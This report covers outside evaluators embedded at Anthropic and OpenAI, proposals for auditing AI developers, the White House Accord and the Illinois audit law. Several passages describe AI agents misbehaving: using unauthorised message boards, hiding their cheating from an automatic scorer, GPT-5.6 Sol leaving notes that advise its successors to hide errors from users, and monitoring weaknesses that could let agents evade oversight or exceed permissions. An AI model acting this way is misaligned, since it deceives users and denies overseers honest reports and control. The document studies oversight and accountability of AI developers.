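Evaluators worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI three times before either company's chief executive made a public pledge about such work. Two of these exercises tested how the companies monitored and restricted their own agents. In both, evaluators found previously unknown weaknesses that could have let agents evade monitoring or exceed their permissions.

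The first took place at Anthropic, where David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems for internal agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and that its staff answered questions and commented on the work throughout. By the time METR published its account in late March, Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses he had found. METR could use the findings in its Frontier Risk Report two months later.

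Many of the systems Rein attacked appear in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had reviewed that report earlier that month, but reading the descriptions of the monitoring systems had not revealed the weaknesses that Rein found by spending three weeks trying to defeat them. METR judged that none of these weaknesses severely undermined the report's main claims.

In the second engagement, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and let them talk to staff. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

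The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the damage went or whether the proposed fixes were adequate. Almost all of the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators also couldn't query the prototype, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

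In late July, METR had called for broader investigations into which "motives" drive an agent's misbehaviour and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The OpenAI investigation could establish what the agents said they were trying to do, but not how they came to behave that way.

The volume of material was also a problem. In comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, readers noted that the team had used about $400,000 worth of AI models, at OpenAI's expense, to analyse roughly a week of activity. The team relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that the behaviour it described was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught this, but they did not have time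 to read everything themselves.

The 91-page public report came out on 26 August. OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. OpenAI published its own account the same day, but the investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not vouch for it.

The third engagement overlapped with the investigation but was separate from it. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Reuters reports that they could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and that they used company devices that never left the building.

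OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word, as it did with GPT-5.5's jailbreak. The findings describe the system as of 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

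### The September pledges and what followed

In a September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026). On 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

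The details were harder to negotiate. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

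Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly. Evaluators in the top tier also get access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in this tier, and six of its people have Anthropic laptops and office space.

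OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will put six people inside the company for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps, ITPro reports. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for them, but it will also publish some findings.

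The closest comparison is between METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, since each has six people.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Models, code, data and training records relevant to the agreed questions |
| Choice of questions | METR independently assesses models, safety practices and risk management | OpenAI and Apollo agree on the claims, models and periods in advance |
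| Redaction | Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly dispute a removal | OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with alignment colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff, though Apollo can suggest names |

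The terms for METR in the table come from Reuters and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and most of Apollo's come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because the information would make OpenAI look bad. This limit is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI's reason is a permitted one when it can't see the material.

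The rules on interviews differ most. According to Apollo's account, reproduced by thezvi, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The limit on publication protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that an employee who knows about an undocumented problem can't easily get it into the report.

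Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues that these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

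Von Arx is right about the pledge, since someone who needs permission to speak to colleagues does not have employee-like access in any ordinary sense. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, and thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's promise. The agreements are still a clear improvement on the summer's arrangements. Within the training run OpenAI has selected, METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns. The Hugging Face investigators had much less freedom to do this.

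### Seven design questions

Resident inspectors are common in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but those industries have long had rules for them. Charnock and colleagues at GovAI set out seven questions that anyone setting up an embedded assessment of an AI developer has to settle, and recommend answers.

1. What can evaluators examine? The paper recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. On monitoring, evaluators would check whether it covers the actions that matter, whether it flags the harmful ones and whether anyone reviews the flags. Later assessments could cover the protection of model weights, or whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

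2. How do they gather information? They need infrastructure, documents and people. The paper recommends the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators should get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. METR's terms at Anthropic are fairly close to this, whereas OpenAI decides access according to what each agreed assessment needs.

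3. How long does the assessment last? It can have a fixed length, a flexible one or no end date. The paper recommends continuous assessment, because models change quickly and somebody has to check that fixes still work. Where that isn't feasible yet, it accepts periodic visits of flexible length as a temporary substitute.

4. When does it happen? The developer can choose the moment, or assessments can follow a timetable, respond to events or come unannounced. A developer that chooses the moment can put its systems in order first. The paper wants serious incidents and important changes to trigger a targeted investigation in addition to the continuous work.

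5. What terms apply? The two sides should agree in advance on access, the handling of secrets, legal protection and the evaluator's independence. Without such an agreement, they have to negotiate after an incident, when speed matters most and the developer has the most reason to keep the scope narrow.

6. What can the public read? The options run from nothing at all to a detailed report. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evidence, the limitations and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions matter to the conclusions. The summary of the monitoring review at OpenAI would have failed this standard.

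7. Who hears about a serious problem? A named senior employee should answer for the company's response, and the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, the paper adds, the worst of them should reach a government body if nothing else has worked.

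None of these recommendations lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Even the strongest form of escalation is a warning, and its value depends on whether the recipient has the power to act and is willing to do so.

### Testing a developer's claims one by one

Apollo starts from specific statements about safety and tests whether the evidence supports each one. At OpenAI it will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

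- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, the company would be able to detect the reasoning.

The first claim rests on Apollo Research's broader argument that tests of a finished model can't settle whether it schemes, and that outsiders should routinely examine the training itself. They would study checkpoints, the tasks and rewards the model trained on, and how the developer responded to warning signs. OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates why this matters. The company found that the model had begun leaving notes that advised its successors to hide errors from users, a habit that someone who saw only the final answers could easily miss.

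The claims depend on one another. If the company can't detect reasoning about subversion, a clean record of internal use is much less reassuring, because the record may be missing attempts. In safety-case terms, the first three claims support an argument that the model would not try to cause harm, and the fourth helps support an argument that the company would stop it if it tried.

This method has an advantage over a general review because readers can see which statements Apollo tested, which held up and which it could not assess. A developer also can't answer a failed claim by pointing to its good work elsewhere.

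But the answers cover only what the claims cover. The third claim might be true of the models and months that OpenAI and Apollo have agreed to examine and false elsewhere in the company. A narrow definition of subversion could also exclude most of the worst incident so far, which happened in July. OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer, but the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

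A list of claims also can't include a problem nobody has thought of. METR's assessment at OpenAI partly makes up for this, because it will search a training run for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Doing both seems sensible.

### Small teams and chosen evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and thinks their number should grow as the models become more capable.

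The early engagements suggest that a small team is good at finding faults but not at ruling them out. One person at Anthropic and two at OpenAI found several weaknesses in about three weeks each. But if six people find nothing serious in a quarter, they may not have looked in the right place. METR could afford to expand, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August, according to its *Updates*, but Anthropic would also have to let more people in.

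A harder problem is that developers choose their evaluators. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it needs their permission to do the work. One LessWrong reader argued that the investigation was not independent in any real sense, because OpenAI could redact the findings and decline to invite the same people next time. Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to a report by The Information that thezvi relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

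Some evidence goes against the strongest version of this criticism. METR contradicted Anthropic's conclusions about automated research in May, and Anthropic gave it deeper access afterwards. thezvi considers all four of OpenAI's choices good ones. But a company that gives a critic more access one year can still drop it the next, and outsiders may never learn which evaluators it decided not to ask. Better contracts won't remove that pressure as long as the developer chooses its own evaluators.

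### Trade secrets and the dismissals at OpenAI

People who move between rival companies could carry secrets with them, and an evaluator's own systems could leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, which began in early May, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly in search of access to frontier models. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either case, and it has since tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials and data.

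Charnock and colleagues argue that this risk is easier to manage when evaluators work on site, because the material can stay in the building. A developer can also vet evaluators, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. OpenAI's rule that devices stay on the premises is a reasonable example. These measures protect secrets without restricting in advance what an evaluator may conclude.

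Secrecy is hardest to handle when the withheld information also bears on safety. Anthropic doesn't share its models' architectures, or internal designs, with METR because it sees a high risk of leaks. But an architecture can determine whether a model writes out its reasoning in a form people can read. If a developer adopted a design that hid the reasoning, an evaluator without access to the design might have trouble assessing the change.

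This also came up in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with that person. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

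OpenAI maintains that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. According to Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* on his blog, thezvi, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It has not said publicly what the rest of the misconduct was.

The researchers call this a pretext. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual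 property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the three researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new architectures that could make models harder to understand or control.

Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution about private conversations. A company can have a real secret to protect and still welcome the departure of its critics. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it signed METR up again in November.

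The dispute still makes embedded assessment harder, because evaluators rely on staff for information that isn't in the documents. Without a written rule on what they may tell an assessor, employees are safest saying very little.

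## Proposals for independent audits of AI developers

An audit compares what a company does with a stated standard. It requires the standard, evidence, a formal finding, and someone who will rely on the finding to make a decision, whereas a test may produce only evidence. AISI reported how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in a simulation, but did not judge whether that rate was acceptable, because no standard set a maximum. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI come closer to auditing, since they check the companies' claims, but they have no common standard for deciding whether a claim passes.

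How sure an auditor must be depends on who will rely on the finding. An insurer setting a developer's premium can accept more doubt than a government deciding whether a rival country is complying with an AI agreement.

### Auditing a single promise

In a hypothetical example, the developer Northgate promises in its framework that staff will not connect its model, Larch, to any new tool until a reviewer has approved it. An insurer wants to know whether Northgate kept this promise from January to June.

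The auditor first turns the promise into a question they can answer from records: did a named reviewer approve each new tool before anyone connected it? Because "new" is ambiguous, the auditor and Northgate agree in writing that an updated tool counts as new only if it has additional permissions. They do this before the auditor sees any records, so that neither side can choose a definition to get the result it wants.

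The auditor then requests the review procedure, the register of approvals and the access system's log of every tool Larch has used. The log matters most because the register lists only reviews that took place. The register has 37 approvals, all properly signed, but the log has 40 tools. The dates show that 34 of the approvals came before the tool was in use and three came afterwards. An engineer explains in an interview that the reviewer was on leave and a deadline was close. Because a signature alone is weak evidence of a review, the auditor also picks ten approvals and asks the reviewers to show what they examined, and they can do so for all ten.

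Northgate may correct factual errors in the draft. It shows that one of the three unapproved tools is an approved tool under a new name. That leaves 39 tools, of which three were approved late and two were not approved. Northgate also asks the auditor to call the late approvals "administrative". The auditor refuses and records the objection in the report.

The auditor's published opinion is that Northgate broke its promise for five of 39 tools. The auditor also states that the audit excluded tools used by contractors and did not check whether the log was complete, and recommends that the access system block unapproved tools automatically. The insurer could make that change a condition of cover. But the opinion doesn't establish whether reviewing tools makes Larch safe, because the auditor assessed only whether Northgate kept its promise, and a company can fully keep a weak promise.

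### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. Under its definition, independent outsiders use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that could supply these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea as well as expertise.

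The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that arise from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. To judge these risks, auditors would examine the company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They would examine hardware because records of computing use can reveal undisclosed training runs.

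Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one part can mislead readers about the rest. A developer may control its flagship product well but give an internal research model wider permissions and weaker monitoring. At OpenAI in July, an unreleased prototype did most of the damage. A company may also protect its public service well but store the weights on a less secure system. Audit findings can also go out of date, for example if an engineer relaxes a filter the following week.

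The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on a finding. Its cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Main evidence | Example of a finding | What the auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal documents and the company's own statements | In three weeks, no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Hidden abilities, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
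| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with some model internals, unredacted safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | The company's tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rule | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and undisclosed training runs | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous monitoring, full model internals and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
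| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's current work inside Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, such as months of access and contact with staff. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

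A finding at any level would lapse when the facts behind it changed. Auditors might review governance and other slow-changing matters once or twice a year, and return after a major release or incident. Automated monitoring might cover filters and other settings that change daily.

The levels measure how sure the auditor is that a developer meets a standard, regardless of how demanding the standard is. An AAL-4 audit could establish with near certainty that a developer had kept a commitment that does not improve safety. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI. Until these exist, more rigorous auditing will mostly produce better evidence about whether companies follow their own rules.

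### Accrediting and paying auditors

Auditors seeking accreditation would first have to show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in specialities such as biosecurity. Organisations would earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. Specialists without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor, who would be responsible for the whole audit. The authors estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, which makes this flexibility necessary. They suggest training academics, including graduate students, to expand the supply of auditors.

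A further body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), would oversee the auditors. The PCAOB oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The AI oversight body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To check quality, it might have a second team repeat an audit with the same access.

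Evaluators currently get their funding from philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Under the proposal, an auditor's fee could not depend on the result, and lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. Audit firms would have to keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often see a risk to independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm specializing in frontier AI would struggle to stay below those levels because there are so few developers to audit.

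Brundage and colleagues think these rules are insufficient if companies still choose and pay their auditors. They suggest the money could instead come from insurers, an industry levy, business customers or a fund run by a regulator. They don't pick one, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money when an auditor is too lenient. However, their losses stop at the policy limit, so they have less reason to care about the catastrophes that worry people most. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with ordinary operational risks.

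### Compliance reviews and internal audit

The Northgate example was a compliance review, the narrower kind of audit, in which the reviewer asks only whether the company follows its own framework. GovAI's 2025 paper *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* expects such reviews to make companies more likely to comply, and to give boards and outsiders better reason to believe that they do. It also identifies drawbacks, including cost, the risk of leaks and possible damage to the company's reputation, which practices borrowed from other industries could partly reduce. Reducing the reputational risk too far would be a mistake, because the prospect of bad publicity is a large part of a company's reason to comply.

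A company commissioning a review has to settle six matters:

- who conducts it
- what information the reviewer can use
- how the reviewer assesses compliance
- what the public learns
- how the findings affect development and deployment
- when it takes place

The GovAI paper offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each matter. The last two largely determine whether a review can prevent harm. A review can hold up a release if the reviewer has to finish and the company has to fix any breach before the release. Anthropic's yearly procedural review can reveal that the company skipped a required step, but usually only after the model is in use.

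An internal audit team can check a company's controls much more often than an outside auditor. It reports directly to the board, so it doesn't depend on the managers whose work it examines. Gomez and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the head of the team proposes an audit plan based on the company's greatest risks, and the board approves it. At Northgate, such a team could have compared the tool log with the register every month and found the first unapproved tool long before the outside auditor arrived.

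The audit team can consist of employees, an outside firm, or an internal head who brings in specialists. The last arrangement suits AI developers fairly well because employees can handle the most secret material while the specialists bring skills and some independence. Gomez and colleagues also find that governance checks cost less than model checks and delay releases less. Governance is therefore a sensible place for a new team to start, though checking it won't reveal what a model can do.

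Brundage and colleagues don't regard internal auditors' findings as independent enough to reassure outsiders, because the auditors work for the company. The findings are more useful to the company's directors, who otherwise have to rely on management's own account of whether its controls work.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

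The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
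3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they reveal.

The first layer covers training, so the commitments begin well before a launch. The second and fourth layers resemble the internal audit arrangement that Gomez and colleagues describe. The accord is sound as a list of who should check whom.

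The accord leaves out almost everything that would make the checks reliable. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, and no agency supervises it. National Law Review points out that it doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, which methods to use or whether anyone publishes the results. The government does not choose or approve the auditors. The accord also doesn't say what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem, so the committee could let a release go ahead while the company works on a fix.

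Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. In one example, a firm audits controls that it helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but nothing in the accord bars a firm from auditing controls it helped to design.

The clearest step so far to implement the accord is OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors. None of the assessors is responsible for giving an opinion on OpenAI's controls as a whole. The accord probably allows this through the words "or evaluator". It is unclear what most of the other signatories have done. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and good standards could considerably strengthen the accord, whose text is weak.

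On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. The accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps". Lawmakers in Illinois, California and Congress have taken up audits separately.

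### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The main objection to all these plans is that a company will hire an auditor who pleases it. Auditors know that a harsh report may lose them the next contract, so standards can fall even without bribery.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, continued to select and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' readings. In the second year,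 the assigned auditors could also earn more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements.

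Financial auditing is an example of a system that the United States reformed while still letting companies pay their auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so challenging Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. It also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, required lead partners to rotate, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues think that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest, and that many people wrongly expect an audit to guarantee there is no fraud.

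Some of this would transfer easily to AI. A developer's board committee could hire the auditor, the auditor could be barred from consulting for the developer, and an outside body could inspect the auditor's work. The accord already calls for such a committee but doesn't specify that it should choose the auditor.

The Gujarat reforms are harder to copy. The auditors there measured emissions against a legal limit, and a second team could measure the same chimney again. If METR and another group disagreed about whether the risk of sabotage was "low", no simple measurement would settle it. Repeat checks would work much better for compliance reviews, since a second auditor could easily recount Northgate's tools. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and only a handful of organisations can currently examine a frontier developer in depth.

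A central fund would also solve less of the problem in AI than it did in Gujarat. METR already works without payment from the developers but still depends on them for access. For auditors to be independent in practice, whoever assigned them would need the power to make developers grant access, which a voluntary accord doesn't provide.

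## Laws that require or regulate audits: Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act

A law, unlike a voluntary accord, can force a developer to open its records to an auditor. Illinois adopted the first American law of this kind on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had laws on transparency and incident reporting, and that Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has since passed two laws about the auditors themselves. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set up a national system and override much of what the states have done.

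### The Illinois audit

The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a short report with each release and tell the state about serious incidents, but they don't need a framework or an auditor. A well-funded laboratory with few customers would have only these lighter duties, however capable its models were.

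The act is about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
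- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only much larger harms, so a developer with a similar framework might need to broaden it or write a separate document to meet Illinois's requirements.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The act leaves the developer to decide what to do about each topic.

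The audits start on the same date. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the act, explains any material departure, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have the authority they need. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The act also leaves unclear what counts as a financial interest. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI supplied the computing credits for METR's inquiry into its agents, and the act doesn't settle whether such a gift would disqualify an auditor.

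Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, without redactions, but the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and take no notes. The act gives auditors no right to interview staff. Employees who tell an auditor that the company has broken the act are protected from retaliation. Those who warn an auditor about a danger that breaks no rule probably aren't, because the act protects disclosures about such dangers only when they are made to public authorities or to people with authority inside the company. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that this gap could matter.

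Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them. State officials can ask for the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version, so nobody in government has a clear right to see what the developer removed, even if it removed too much.

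Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same penalties for the signed act as the Senate's text: up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to change a decision about a flagship model, so the act will depend heavily on developers wanting to avoid bad publicity for breaking their own rules.

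### What an Illinois audit can establish

The Illinois audit tests compliance, mostly with a framework that the developer wrote. If Northgate set its cyber threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, an auditor could find full compliance while a dangerous model was on sale. The auditor may recommend ways to comply better, but the act doesn't require an opinion on whether the framework would keep people safe.

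Compliance audits can still catch serious problems, such as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, if the auditor tests the safeguards as well as reviewing the paperwork. They would do less to stop a developer from changing its commitments. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and it can loosen a threshold while it is assessing a model. Anthropic's July rewrite of its research threshold would have been lawful as long as the company explained it.

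Making a promise legally enforceable also gives a company a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate framework for legal compliance. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. The wording is close to the tenth topic on the Illinois list, which is catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". But circumvention is only one example in the act, so OpenAI's scope appears narrower than the topic it is meant to address.

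An auditor would presumably check the framework that the developer publishes to satisfy the act. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, so the audit might not cover it. The act's ban on materially false statements about how developers manage catastrophic risk is a partial safeguard. A company that publicly claimed to follow its stricter framework, but didn't, could violate that ban.

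### California and New York

Illinois took most of its text from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and closely follows that law's definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and put it into practice. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal duties that apply before a launch, but the summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to question a decision.

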